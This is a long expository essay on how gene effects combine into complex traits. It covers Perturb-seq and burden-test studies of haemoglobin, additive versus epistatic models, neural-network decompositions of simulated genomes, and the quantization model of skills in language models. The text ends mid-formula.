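Researchers start with a large pool of cells and introduce thousands of different guide molecules, each of which silences one gene. They select the cells that received a single guide and give them time to adjust. They then sequence the RNA in each cell to find out which gene the guide silenced and how active the other genes are. If the RNA of gene B averages 100 units in untreated cells and 80 units in cells without a working gene A, then gene A normally promotes gene B. The experiment does not show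 whether this effect is direct or passes through other genes.

Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) combined this method with human genetics in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, which appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and later in *Nature*. When they began, the only published genome-wide Perturb-seq data came from K562, a leukaemia cell line that resembles the precursors of red blood cells, so they had to find traits that suited these cells. Among 468 heritable traits in the UK Biobank, only those that describe red blood cells and their precursors had significantly more heritability than expected in the DNA active in K562. They chose three of these traits and concentrated on the average amount of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per red blood cell. People with too little haemoglobin in their red cells can develop anaemia.

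For the human side of the comparison, Ota and colleagues used burden tests on 454,787 people. Unlike most GWAS hits, these tests show whether losing a particular gene raises or lowers the trait. Few people carry a disabled copy of any given gene, so many of the estimates are imprecise, and they adjusted each one using information about similar genes. The main results also appeared without this adjustment, but were weaker.

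The test began with *HBA1*, one of the three genes that encode adult haemoglobin. People with a disabled copy of *HBA1* have much less haemoglobin per red cell, as expected of a core gene. If other genes influence the trait by regulating *HBA1*, and silencing one of them in the laboratory lowers *HBA1* activity, then people with a disabled copy of that gene should also have less haemoglobin per red cell.

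Ota and colleagues tested this prediction on 9,498 genes. The effect of silencing a gene on *HBA1* was positively correlated with the effect of disabling the same gene in people (p = 3×10⁻⁷). The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't show how strong it is. Among the ten genes with the largest effects on haemoglobin per cell, silencing seven had a significant effect on *HBA1*, all in the direction that the human data predicted. Random guesses would get all seven directions right with a probability of 1 in 128.

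Two further comparisons make a coincidence less likely. *HBA1* gave a stronger correlation than any other gene active in K562 cells, even though the calculation did not use its role in haemoglobin. The regulators of *HBA1* also predicted effects only on red-cell traits.

The same test worked less well with GWAS data. Compared with other genes, the 200 genes with the most significant effects on *HBA1* had 6.3 times the odds of being a burden-test hit, but 2.1 times the odds of being the nearest gene to a GWAS hit. Ota and colleagues doubt that errors in matching variants to genes fully explain this difference, because the same GWAS hits were strongly enriched in some known pathways.

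### Sixty programs

*HBA1* is only one gene, and the silencing experiment measured the activity of thousands. Ota and colleagues judged that the data were not good enough to reconstruct every link between individual genes, so they grouped genes that tend to be active together into programs. The method they used describes each cell by how active each program is, and each program by how heavily it involves each gene (the gene's loading). The predicted activity of a gene in a cell is then a sum:

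activity = (program 1 level × loading 1) + (program 2 level × loading 2) + …

If a cell has a haemoglobin program at level 3 and a cell-division program at level 1, a gene with loadings of 2 and 0.5 on them, respectively, has a predicted activity of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. All the levels and loadings are zero or positive, so programs can only add to a gene's activity.

Ota and colleagues chose to use 60 programs after comparing 30, 60, 90 and 120 for accuracy and stability. The programs still correspond to recognisable biology. All 60 contained unusually many genes from at least one known functional category. For 55 of them, Ota and colleagues also found a regulatory protein that binds near the program's genes and whose silencing changes the program's activity.

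For each program, they asked whether disabling the program's own genes changes the trait in people, and whether the genes that raise or lower the program's activity have matching effects on the trait. For haemoglobin production, the answer to both questions was yes, and the directions agreed. For two other programs, the answers seemed to conflict.

One was the program for S phase, the stage at which a dividing cell copies its DNA. Genes that increase the program's activity tend to raise haemoglobin per red cell, while the genes in the program tend to lower it. The silencing experiment suggested why. Silencing a regulator of S phase changed the share of cells in that phase, whereas silencing the program's own genes barely changed the share but made the cells grow more slowly. As red blood cells form, slower division leads to fewer and larger cells, each with more haemoglobin, so a working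 gene in the program lowers haemoglobin per cell.

The other was autophagy, the recycling process that also appeared among the top GWAS hits for Crohn's disease. Maturing red cells depend on it. Regulators of the autophagy program were strongly associated with haemoglobin per cell, but disabling the program's own genes had no significant average effect. Ota and colleagues suggest that the activity of these genes indicates how much autophagy occurs but does not control it, possibly because some of them can substitute for one another. A standard search for pathways with many associated genes would probably have missed autophagy's role if it had looked only at the program's own genes.

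### A map with directions

The final model for haemoglobin per cell contains five programs (haemoglobin production and four related to cell division) and the regulators of three programs (haemoglobin production, autophagy and the later stages of cell division). For a regulator, the predicted effect is

effect of gene x = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃

where each b is the effect of silencing gene x on one of the three programs, and each w is the estimated effect of that program on the trait. This has the same form as the omnigenic formula for the effect of a variant, with programs in place of core genes.

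The gene *SUPT5H* shows how a gene's separate effects add up. It promotes haemoglobin production and inhibits both autophagy and the later stages of cell division. All three effects raise the amount of haemoglobin per cell, so their combined effect should be large. In people, disabling *SUPT5H* has one of the largest effects of any gene, and can cause a condition resembling thalassaemia, an inherited shortage of haemoglobin.

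The model correctly predicted the direction of effect for 43 (73%) of the 59 genes it covered that have large effects on haemoglobin, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Ota and colleagues also rebuilt the model with one gene left out each time, and it still predicted the missing genes better than chance (p = 5×10⁻⁵). The published diagram makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because it includes only genes whose direction the model got right.

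The model also explains some differences between traits. Most genes that raise haemoglobin per cell lower the variation in red-cell size. The model correctly predicted this pattern for 14 of the 16 genes it includes that have strong effects in opposite directions on the two traits. Three genes affect both traits in the same direction, and the model correctly predicted two of them. One is *CAD*, which inhibits both haemoglobin production and a program that maintains precursor cells. The first effect lowers haemoglobin per cell, and the second lowers the variation in size. A genetic correlation between the two traits could not have shown that *CAD* acts by two separate routes.

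### The right cells

Ota and colleagues compared the K562 results with burden tests for many other traits to see whether the same cell line could be used to study them. They found almost no relationship for lymphocyte and eosinophil counts. These two kinds of white blood cell develop from the same stem cells as red blood cells, but their regulatory networks seem too different for K562 to be a useful model.

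A few traits outside the red-cell family showed significant correlations, including body-mass index and, most strongly, IGF-1 level. These correlations appeared to be driven by genes involved in cell growth and division, which work similarly in many tissues. Results from one cell type may therefore transfer when a trait depends on such general processes, but not when it depends on something specific to another cell type. Studying urate with this method will probably require kidney cells.

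### Tests in diabetes, yeast and colitis

In *Genome-wide aggregated trans-effects on risk of type 1 diabetes* (2023), Iakovliev and colleagues compared 4,964 Scottish patients with type 1 diabetes to 7,497 controls to test their prediction about the combined effects of distant variants. They used a study of gene expression in the blood of 31,684 people to calculate about 4,100 scores, each of which combines the effects of variants far from a gene on that gene's activity.

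At a strict threshold, 219 of the scores were associated with diabetes, but many of these associations are probably not causal. A variant that affects both the disease and the activity of fifty genes can make fifty scores correlate with the disease, even if none of those genes influences it. Iakovliev and colleagues therefore favoured scores that drew on at least about five separate regions, which left nine likely core genes. Seven of the nine affect regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

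Mutations in three of the nine genes cause single-gene forms of autoimmune diabetes. This overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because *STAT1* and *FOXP3* made the list only under a looser standard that the researchers applied to genes already known to cause such disorders. Only *CTLA4* met the usual standard. Its evidence from distant variants (p = 2×10⁻²⁸) was far stronger than its evidence from nearby ones (p = 3×10⁻⁵), as the omnigenic model predicts. A second analysis, which used protein levels instead of gene activity, produced a different list, and only *LAG3* was strongly associated with the disease in both.

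The nine genes explain little of the disease. About half of its genetic risk comes from the HLA region, a group of immune genes that the analysis excluded. The score for *FOXP3* accounts for about 2% of the other half, on a scale that measures how well genes separate patients from controls. If the contributions of the nine scores simply add, they account for about 10%. The true share may be higher, because the gene expression study tested only 10,317 variants for distant effects.

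Biologists have a fairly good map of which yeast genes regulate which others. In *Quantitative omnigenic model discovers interpretable genome-wide associations*, Ruzickova, Hledik and Tkačik (2024) used this map to trace how a variant's effect passes from gene to gene. According to *Understanding How Mutations Affect Diseases* (2024), published by their institute, ISTA, the model predicted the activity of yeast genes well and identified the variants most likely to be responsible. The aim was to provide a chain of causes for each prediction, not to predict better than a GWAS. However, the traits were the activity levels of genes, not properties of the whole organism.

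*Trans-eQTL hotspots shape complex traits by modulating cellular states* (Renganaath and Albert, 2025) examined 46 growth traits in a cross between two yeast strains. Genomic locations that influence the activity of many distant genes accounted for particularly large shares of the genetic variation in growth, while local effects on gene activity contributed little to the genetic correlations between gene activity and growth. These results support the idea that distant regulation is important, but a cross between two strains contains far less genetic diversity than a human population.

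In *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025), Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun tested whether core genes respond to disturbances as a group. They studied ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the colon. Of their 693 core genes, 379 cause related single-gene disorders, and a machine-learning model predicted the rest. They then used data from existing experiments in which researchers had silenced thousands of genes, one at a time, in a line of colon cancer cells.

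About a third of these disturbances shifted the activity of the core genes differently from that of 16,117 peripheral genes. Almost none had this effect on random sets of genes or on genes chosen by GWAS. The proportion was similar in two other cell lines, but the disturbances responsible were largely different, which is consistent with Ota and colleagues on the importance of cell type.

This experiment has a weakness as evidence for the omnigenic model, because the machine-learning model chose core genes partly by their links to other genes and their activity in immune tissues. Such genes might respond together whether or not they affect the disease directly, and comparison with random sets does not rule this out. The proportion was also nearly the same for core genes of schizophrenia and coronary artery disease, which could mean that all core genes behave this way or that the selection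 method favours genes that do.

### What the interventions added

In the urate study, the mechanism was known from decades of earlier work on the kidneys, and the GWAS showed which parts of it vary most between people. The haemoglobin study went further because researchers could discover relationships by silencing genes, without knowing them beforehand. Silencing a gene could show whether it promotes or inhibits a process, and the researchers could check the predicted direction against data from people. This depended on using cells similar to those that produce the trait.

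Grouping genes into programs made the results understandable. A handful of programs can explain why two genes with unrelated functions have similar effects, which a list of 9,498 effects on *HBA1* would not. The explanation is still coarse, because the model shows that *SUPT5H* inhibits autophagy, for example, but not the molecular steps involved. The model is also limited to processes that can be detected in RNA, so it may miss changes in a protein's shape or location.

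Much of each trait remains unexplained. For IGF-1 and testosterone, about nine tenths of the SNP-based heritability lies outside the lead pathways, and for urate at least two thirds does. The model of haemoglobin per cell predicts the directions of gene effects, not the share of heritability they explain, and it gets about a quarter of the directions wrong. A Perturb-seq experiment in kidney cells could show whether the genes near the remaining urate variants regulate *SLC2A9* and the other transporters.

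## Why additive models fit traits whose genes interact

Ota and colleagues predicted how a gene affects haemoglobin by adding up its effects on a few programs. But few processes inside a cell are additive. Many proteins work in complexes that fail if one member is missing, and a gene that switches on another gene has no effect if the second one is broken. Geneticists call this kind of dependence epistasis. Polygenic scores leave it out and still predict most human traits about as well as any other method.

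### Neural networks against polygenic scores

A neural network can learn interactions that a weighted sum cannot represent, so networks should beat polygenic scores if interactions matter much for prediction. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested this on 28 traits, 21 of them cancers, using data from 125,000 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank. They trained each network in two versions, one normal and one without the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its total. Without that function, a network is a chain of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum. The gap in accuracy therefore indicates how much nonlinearity the normal version learned.

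The normal networks explained slightly more variance than the linear ones, by a median of 6.9% with genetic data alone and 3.8% when the data included environmental factors. But they performed worse than standard methods, even though their inputs included the weights from a published polygenic score. With genetic data alone, they reached 93% of the performance of that score. With environmental factors included, they reached 95% of the performance of a regression on the score and the same factors.

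Some of the apparent nonlinearity may come from causal variants missing from the data rather than from interacting genes. A missing variant may lie near two measured ones. If people with particular alleles at both neighbours nearly always carry the causal allele, and people with only one of those alleles seldom do, the two neighbours will appear to interact. Kelemen and colleagues call this joint tagging. They tried to remove it from the real data by multiplying each allele count by its published weight, which already accounts for linkage disequilibrium.

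They also simulated an extreme trait in which all the genetic variance came from interactions among four variants at a time. Even then, the normal networks did only about 10% better than the linear ones.

### An outcome that needs every part

A short calculation shows how an additive model can fit a process that is not additive. Suppose an outcome Y is 1 if all k parts are present and 0 otherwise, and each part is present independently with probability p.

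1. The outcome occurs with probability pᵏ, so its variance is pᵏ(1 − pᵏ).
2. The best additive model gives each part a slope equal to the difference in the average outcome with and without that part. With it, the outcome occurs if the other k − 1 parts are present, which has probability pᵏ⁻¹. Without it, the outcome never occurs. The slope is therefore pᵏ⁻¹.
3. The presence of one part has variance p(1 − p). The k parts together explain k · (pᵏ⁻¹)² · p(1 − p).
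4. Dividing this by the total variance gives the additive share:

k · pᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that exactly one part is missing, and the denominator is the probability that at least one is. The additive share is therefore the fraction of failures in which only one part is missing. If parts almost always go missing one at a time, an additive model has very little error.

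Here are 100 typical cases for two parts, when the parts are common and when they are rare.

| Parts present | Outcome | Cases if p = 0.9 | Additive prediction | Cases if p = 0.1 | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 81 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.19 |
| One | 0 | 18 | 0.09 | 18 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | −0.81 | 81 | −0.01 |
| **Variance explained** | | | **95%** | | **18%** |

When each of two parts is present with probability p = 0.9, the additive model predicts badly only when both are missing. With ten parts, it explains 96% of the variance at p = 0.99, 59% at p = 0.9 and 1% at p = 0.5.

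The mechanism is the same throughout, so a good additive fit is little evidence that a mechanism is additive. It shows only that the combinations a sum predicts badly are rare in the population studied. An experimenter who removes both parts creates such a combination. The same applies to neural networks. When researchers fit additive scores to the components of an image classifier, for example, p is the share of components they leave intact.

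The slope also changes with p, because the effect of one part depends on how often the other is present. The same part has an effect size of 0.9 in the first population and 0.1 in the second.

### Rare alleles

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) made the classical version of this argument in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*. They asked how large the additive variance should be when genes do not act additively. The additive variance is the part of the genetic variance that the best-fitting sum of allele effects explains.

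A recessive trait is an example of the rule above with k = 2, since a person needs two copies of the recessive allele to have it. The additive share of the variance is 95% if the allele has a frequency of 90%, and 18% if it has a frequency of 10%. But the rarer allele hardly ever produces the trait, so it generates only about a fifteenth as much total variance. If a trait depends on equal numbers of recessive alleles at these two frequencies, all with equal effects, the additive share of its total variance is 90%. Hill and colleagues also found, in many models, that the frequencies that make the additive share small usually make the total variance small.

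They then averaged over the allele frequencies expected if only mutation and chance determine how common alleles become. Most variants then have one rare allele, so nearly everyone carries either no copy of it or one, and a straight line fits two points perfectly. In a population of 1,000, the additive share of genetic variance was 80% for complete dominance and 76% when two genes both had to work. It was 92% in a model where an allele raises the trait alongside one version of a second gene and lowers it alongside the other. The additive share in that last model is zero when all alleles have a frequency of 50%.

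The argument has a limit, because the additive share falls as more genes have to act together. The additive share was practically zero in a model where a trait changes only if 100 genes all fail. Hill and colleagues reply that siblings would hardly resemble each other in such a trait, but they do resemble each other in real traits.

Twin studies also provide evidence for the additive model. Identical twins share all their alleles and fraternal twins share half on average, so purely additive effects should make identical twins twice as similar. Interactions should make them more than twice as similar, because even a small genetic difference can break up a combination of alleles. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. A shared home lowers this ratio, so it could be hiding some interactions, but the two effects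 would have to cancel almost exactly. *Open problems in human trait genetics* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of nearly all the twin studies published since 1958 as strong support for the additive model.

### What a variance share leaves open

The additive variance is large partly because geneticists fit it first. A regression on allele counts explains as much variance as it can, leaving only the remainder for dominance and interactions. In *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) fit other terms first. In one analysis, they treated people with one and two copies of an allele as identical, as if every variant were fully dominant. In another, they paired variants at random and used only the product of the two genotypes, as if only interactions mattered.

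Both codings were arbitrary, yet in simulations they almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, even when the true effects were additive. For height in 5,497 people, both gave higher estimates than the usual additive coding. A large additive share therefore doesn't prove that interactions are unimportant, because by the same reasoning these results would prove that additive effects are unimportant. Huang and Mackay do not recommend using their codings in practice. They conclude that geneticists can learn how genes act only by identifying the variants and testing them, for example by editing genes.

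This criticism does not undermine the calculations of Hill and colleagues, who never claimed that genes act additively. The two sides disagree about whether interactions are important, which depends on the purpose. A cattle breeder needs the additive variance because it determines how the next generation will respond to selection, while someone who wants to know what happens when two genes fail together needs the interaction.

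Hill and colleagues warned that interactions could make effect sizes differ between populations, as the slope does in the two-part example. Yengo and colleagues found similar effects on height across ancestry groups, which suggests that interactions do not greatly distort the effects of common variants on height.

In *The Epistasis Boundary*, Sverdlov and Thompson (2018) ask which nonlinear systems a linear model can represent well. They derive three conditions, which they call directional consistency, environmental compensability and pathway redundancy. Directional consistency means that an allele that raises the trait in one person should not lower it in another. If a system meets all three conditions, a linear model can represent it well on a suitable scale. For instance, effects that multiply become additive when the trait is expressed as a logarithm. For systems that do not meet the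 conditions, they show that GWAS can have more trouble detecting a controlling gene than the genes it controls, even if the controlling gene is more important for explaining the biology.

### Where the additive model falls short

Crosses between strains are useful for detecting interactions because few of the alleles are rare. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation in yeast* (Bloom and colleagues, 2015) studied 4,390 offspring of two yeast strains and still found that additive effects contributed more to trait variation than interactions did. But the balance varies. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026) examined ten traits in a yeast population descended from several strains. Genetic differences accounted for 95% to 99% of the variance, and additive effects for only 38%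 to 76%.

The evidence in humans is more disputed. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* (2024) reports signs of interactions in all 25 UK Biobank traits analysed. But the method looks for interactions between nearby variants, and joint tagging can imitate these. Sigurdsson, Louloudis and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* that a neural network predicted type 1 diabetes better than a linear model. About half of the genetic risk for this disease comes from a single region, so a model has far fewer combinations to learn than for a trait like height.

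*The mystery of missing heritability* (Zuk, Hechter and colleagues, 2012) argued that interactions inflate heritability estimates from relatives, creating "phantom heritability" that leads geneticists to search for additive effects that do not exist. The whole-genome data limit how large this inflation can be, since additive effects there accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives.

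### Recovering interactions from a trained network

If a network has learned interactions, can researchers extract them? The biotechnology company Arcadia Science tested this with simulated genomes, for which the right answers were known. In Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025), each of 10,000 genomes has 64 variants, coded −1 or +1, and each variant interacts with exactly one other. Variant i contributes

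xᵢ(βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ)

to the trait, where βᵢ is its additive effect, xⱼ is the state of its partner and βᵢⱼ is the strength of the interaction. The researchers simulated five traits, with additive shares of the genetic variance between 100% and 12%. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to predict all five almost perfectly in genomes it had not been trained on.

The researchers then used a method called equivalent linear mapping. Each neuron in this network leaves a positive total unchanged and multiplies a negative one by 0.01, so for any one genome, each neuron multiplies its total by a fixed number. If the neurons have no added constants, the whole network then reduces to a weighted sum of the 64 inputs that reproduces its output exactly. A different genome changes the sign of some neurons' totals and so gives different weights.

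This gives every genome its own additive model, and interactions appear as differences between the models. If variant i has an additive effect βᵢ of 0.3 and an interaction βᵢⱼ of 0.2 with variant j, its weight should be 0.5 in genomes where variant j is +1 and 0.1 where variant j is −1. The average of the two weights is the additive effect, and half their difference is the interaction.

The average weights closely matched the true additive effects for all five traits. Variants whose weights varied more between genomes had stronger interactions, so the researchers could identify interacting variants before knowing which others they interacted with. They then checked all 2,016 pairs and recovered the interactions at about 86% of their true size. Arcadia Science attributes the shortfall to a training penalty that discourages large weights in the network.

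In a harder test, random noise made up three quarters of the variance in each trait. For two of the four traits with interactions, the network explained less of the variance than the additive effects alone accounted for. For a third, it explained almost exactly as much, as if it had learned no interactions. The estimated interactions still tracked the true ones, but with many false positives. Averaging the estimates from 25 networks removed most of these. But the published code generates new noise for each network, so the average drew on the equivalent of 25 trait measurements for each genome. A study that measures each person once would not have those extra measurements, and retraining on the same measurements would probably help less.

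### Simulated genomes and real ones

The simulation also avoids most difficulties of human data. It has no linkage disequilibrium, so joint tagging cannot occur. Both alleles of every variant have a frequency of about 50%, which makes interactions easiest to detect. Most real variants have one rare allele. At frequencies other than 50%, the average weight does not equal the additive effect. If the partner in the example were +1 in 90% of genomes, the average weight would be 0.46 instead of 0.3, because it would include part of the interaction, as a GWAS effect size does.

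The amount of data is another obstacle. In earlier simulations, Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025) found that networks began to learn interactions only when the number of genomes was at least 20% of the number of possible pairs of variants. With fewer genomes, they learned only the additive effects. The 64-variant test had about four training genomes for every pair. The 12,111 variants known for height form 73 million pairs, so by that rule a network would need genomes from almost 15 million people, nearly three times as many as in the largest GWAS. Choosing a smaller set of promising variants beforehand reduces the number of genomes needed, but it may leave out variants that act mainly through interactions.

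The idea behind equivalent linear mapping came from work on simple networks like Arcadia Science's, and researchers later extended it to image networks and language models. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied it to several language models and reproduced their output for a given text with an error of around one part in a million. An exact sum for one text still falls far short of explaining the model, because the next text needs a different sum. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) acknowledges that this leaves researchers with a large collection of linear models to interpret. In the simulated genomes, the researchers could reduce that collection to 64 additive effects and 32 interactions because they already knew the form of the answer.

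## Next-word prediction: tokens described as monogenic or polygenic

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Unlike with the simulated genomes, nobody knows in advance how many separate effects to look for in one. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model learns a vast number of separate skills, and they borrowed two terms from genetics to describe how tokens depend on these skills. They called a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single skill, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if several skills each improve the prediction.

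A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of about 1 in 1,000 gives a loss of 10 bits. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tries to reconcile two observations. As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to a fixed power of their size. Yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a particular size.

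### Skills in order of usefulness

Michaud and colleagues call each skill a quantum, after Max Planck's discrete units of energy, and make three assumptions:

1. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model therefore has all the skills of a smaller one, plus some more.
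3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law. The k-th quantum is needed with a frequency pₖ proportional to k^−(α+1).

In the simplest version every token is monogenic, and learning its quantum lowers the loss on it from b to a. Each quantum that the model has not learned then adds (b − a)pₖ to the average loss. After n quanta, the average loss above the floor a, called the reducible loss, is

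(b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …) ≈ constant × n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights), n is proportional to the size of the model. The exponent α should then equal the rate at which loss falls with size. In Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, that exponent was 0.083. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. The formula gives these values for α = 0.083:

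| Quanta learned | Reducible loss that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 1 million | 30% |
| 1 billion | 17% |

GWAS of height had similarly diminishing returns.

### A task made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input consists of 100 random bits and a label that selects a subtask. Each subtask has its own three bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, so little partial progress is possible. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the first appears about 2.6 times as often as the second.

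During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Discrete skills can therefore produce a smooth power law, but the researchers built these skills into the data and made every example monogenic.

### Most tokens improve at several sizes

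"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. Average loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, fitted to the six smaller models because the largest did not follow the trend. Token losses were most often close to zero, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits dominated the average.

The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size and hardly changed at the others. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues called the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, with a spectrum in between. They reasoned that if making a model larger only adds quanta, a token whose loss falls at several sizes must benefit from several quanta, whose contributions add up.

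A gradual fall in a token's loss does not prove that the token is polygenic. Suppose the loss is 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits at five successive model sizes. Four quanta that each lower the loss by one bit would produce this series, but so would a single skill, such as choosing the right ending for a French verb, that improves a little with each increase in size. Geneticists had the same difficulty with height until they identified the variants that affect it, but nobody had identified the quanta behind a polygenic token.

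Michaud and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their section on these tokens that the two labels presuppose the first two assumptions, and that what models learn may not be discrete. They add that larger networks might learn entirely different things instead of adding to what smaller ones learn, and that the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one training run for each size. Elsewhere, they call discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption" and accept that a smooth process might explain the data more simply.

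They also tried to find quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated how a small change in each parameter of the smallest model would change the loss, then grouped tokens with similar patterns. Many groups were coherent, including one of tokens that continue a numerical sequence. But the method puts each token in a single group, as if the token were monogenic, and it covered only tokens that the model already predicted confidently, which contribute little to the average loss.

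Group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. But the test is weak, because exponents within that uncertainty have very different implications. An exponent of −1.24 means α = 0.24, so halving the reducible loss would take 18 times as many quanta, rather than the 4,200 times as many implied by the predicted exponent.

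### Sudden drops under a smooth curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the separate contributions behind polygenic tokens by following single models through training instead of comparing models of different sizes. Each training step moves the parameters in many directions at once, and the change in a token's loss is approximately the sum of the changes due to each direction. If movement in one direction lowers the loss by 0.6 bits and movement in another raises it by 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.5. Adding up each direction's contributions over time gives each token one curve per direction. The researchers then grouped tokens with similar curves.

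One test used a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that involve carrying a 1. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group based on the separate curves. About a third of the groups based on the separate curves showed a sudden drop after the average loss had levelled off, while no group based on ordinary loss did. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, some groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

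This is good evidence that a smooth curve for one token can hide sudden changes, at least in small models. Kangaslahti and colleagues picked directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which may exaggerate how sudden the changes are. They also found that movement that lowered the loss on one kind of noun phrase tended to raise it on a similar kind, and for a typical direction they had to set aside about half the tokens because the loss on those tokens increased overall. The quanta model does not allow for this, because in that model learning a skill never makes a prediction worse.

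### The same model trained many times

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, addressed the worry about noise by training small models from hundreds of random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a successful cluster and a failed one. The split remained when they replaced pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous measure of loss. Above a minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

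A similar split appeared in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers randomised part of its final layers 80 times, each time retraining the model on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored close to zero because they had not learned the answer format, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the runs of a model three times as large scored roughly 25% or higher.

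For these skills, learning does seem to be all or nothing. But the results also undermine the test Michaud and colleagues suggested, which was to average over many runs and see whether the loss still drops suddenly. If learning a skill reduces the loss by 4 bits, and 20%, 50% and 80% of runs learn it at three successive sizes, the average reduction is 0.8, 2 and 3.2 bits, even though no single run learns the skill gradually. Researchers therefore need to look at the distribution across runs as well as the average.

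Chance also affects which skills a model of a given size learns, so the second assumption can hold only on average. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which sudden improvement was likely, so their results do not show that the many small improvements in ordinary text are also discrete.

### Skills that depend on one another

The original model treats quanta as independent, which Michaud and colleagues listed among its limitations. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested the order in which language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learn 53 simple tasks and 38 tasks that combine them. One combined task is turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires adding the "-ing" ending and then capitalising the word. Models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, even across families trained on different data, with an average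 rank correlation of 0.81. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and they mostly learned combined tasks after the simple tasks they combine.

The common order supports the second assumption, though the order disappeared when the researchers measured each model against its own best performance instead of a fixed accuracy. Models also learn combined tasks later than the parts, but this is weaker evidence that one skill builds on another. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, will get both right only 72% of the time. It would pass an 80% threshold on both parts before passing it on the combination, even if learning one part didn't help it learn the other.

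*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revised the theory to include dependence between quanta. It defines a quantum's priority as how often examples need it, divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, computing x⁸ directly is hard, but a network that has learned to square a number can do it by squaring three times.

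One test of the idea used tasks in which the answer is 0 if two hidden bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The network had to work out each hidden bit from the input, as in the earlier parity task. In one example, the loss fell to about 0.5 bits when the network learned to work out one hidden bit, stayed there for a while, then dropped again when it learned the other.

This task is polygenic in the sense of Michaud and colleagues, but its two quanta do not have fixed, additive effects. The lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits when neither hidden bit is known, 0.5 when one is known, and zero when both are. The same quantum therefore reduces the loss by 0.31 bits if the network learns it first and by 0.5 if it learns it second. A token may depend on several discrete skills whose effects do not add up, just as a trait can depend on several genes that interact.

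Minniti and colleagues also recovered 13 candidate quanta from the training history of a small network that writes numbers out in English words. A simplified model built from them made the same next-word prediction as the network 85% of the time. They have not yet tried the method on ordinary text or a large language model.

### Model size and data together

In the 2023 model, the number of parameters and the amount of data set separate limits on how many quanta a network can learn. The limit from data arises because each quantum must appear in some minimum number of training examples. With U training tokens, the number of quanta that appear often enough is proportional to U^(1/(1+α)). In a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud returned to the question of how size and data jointly determine the number of skills. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained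 Language Model Pretraining*, tested a formula based on that essay. For a model with N parameters it is

n = 1 / (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))

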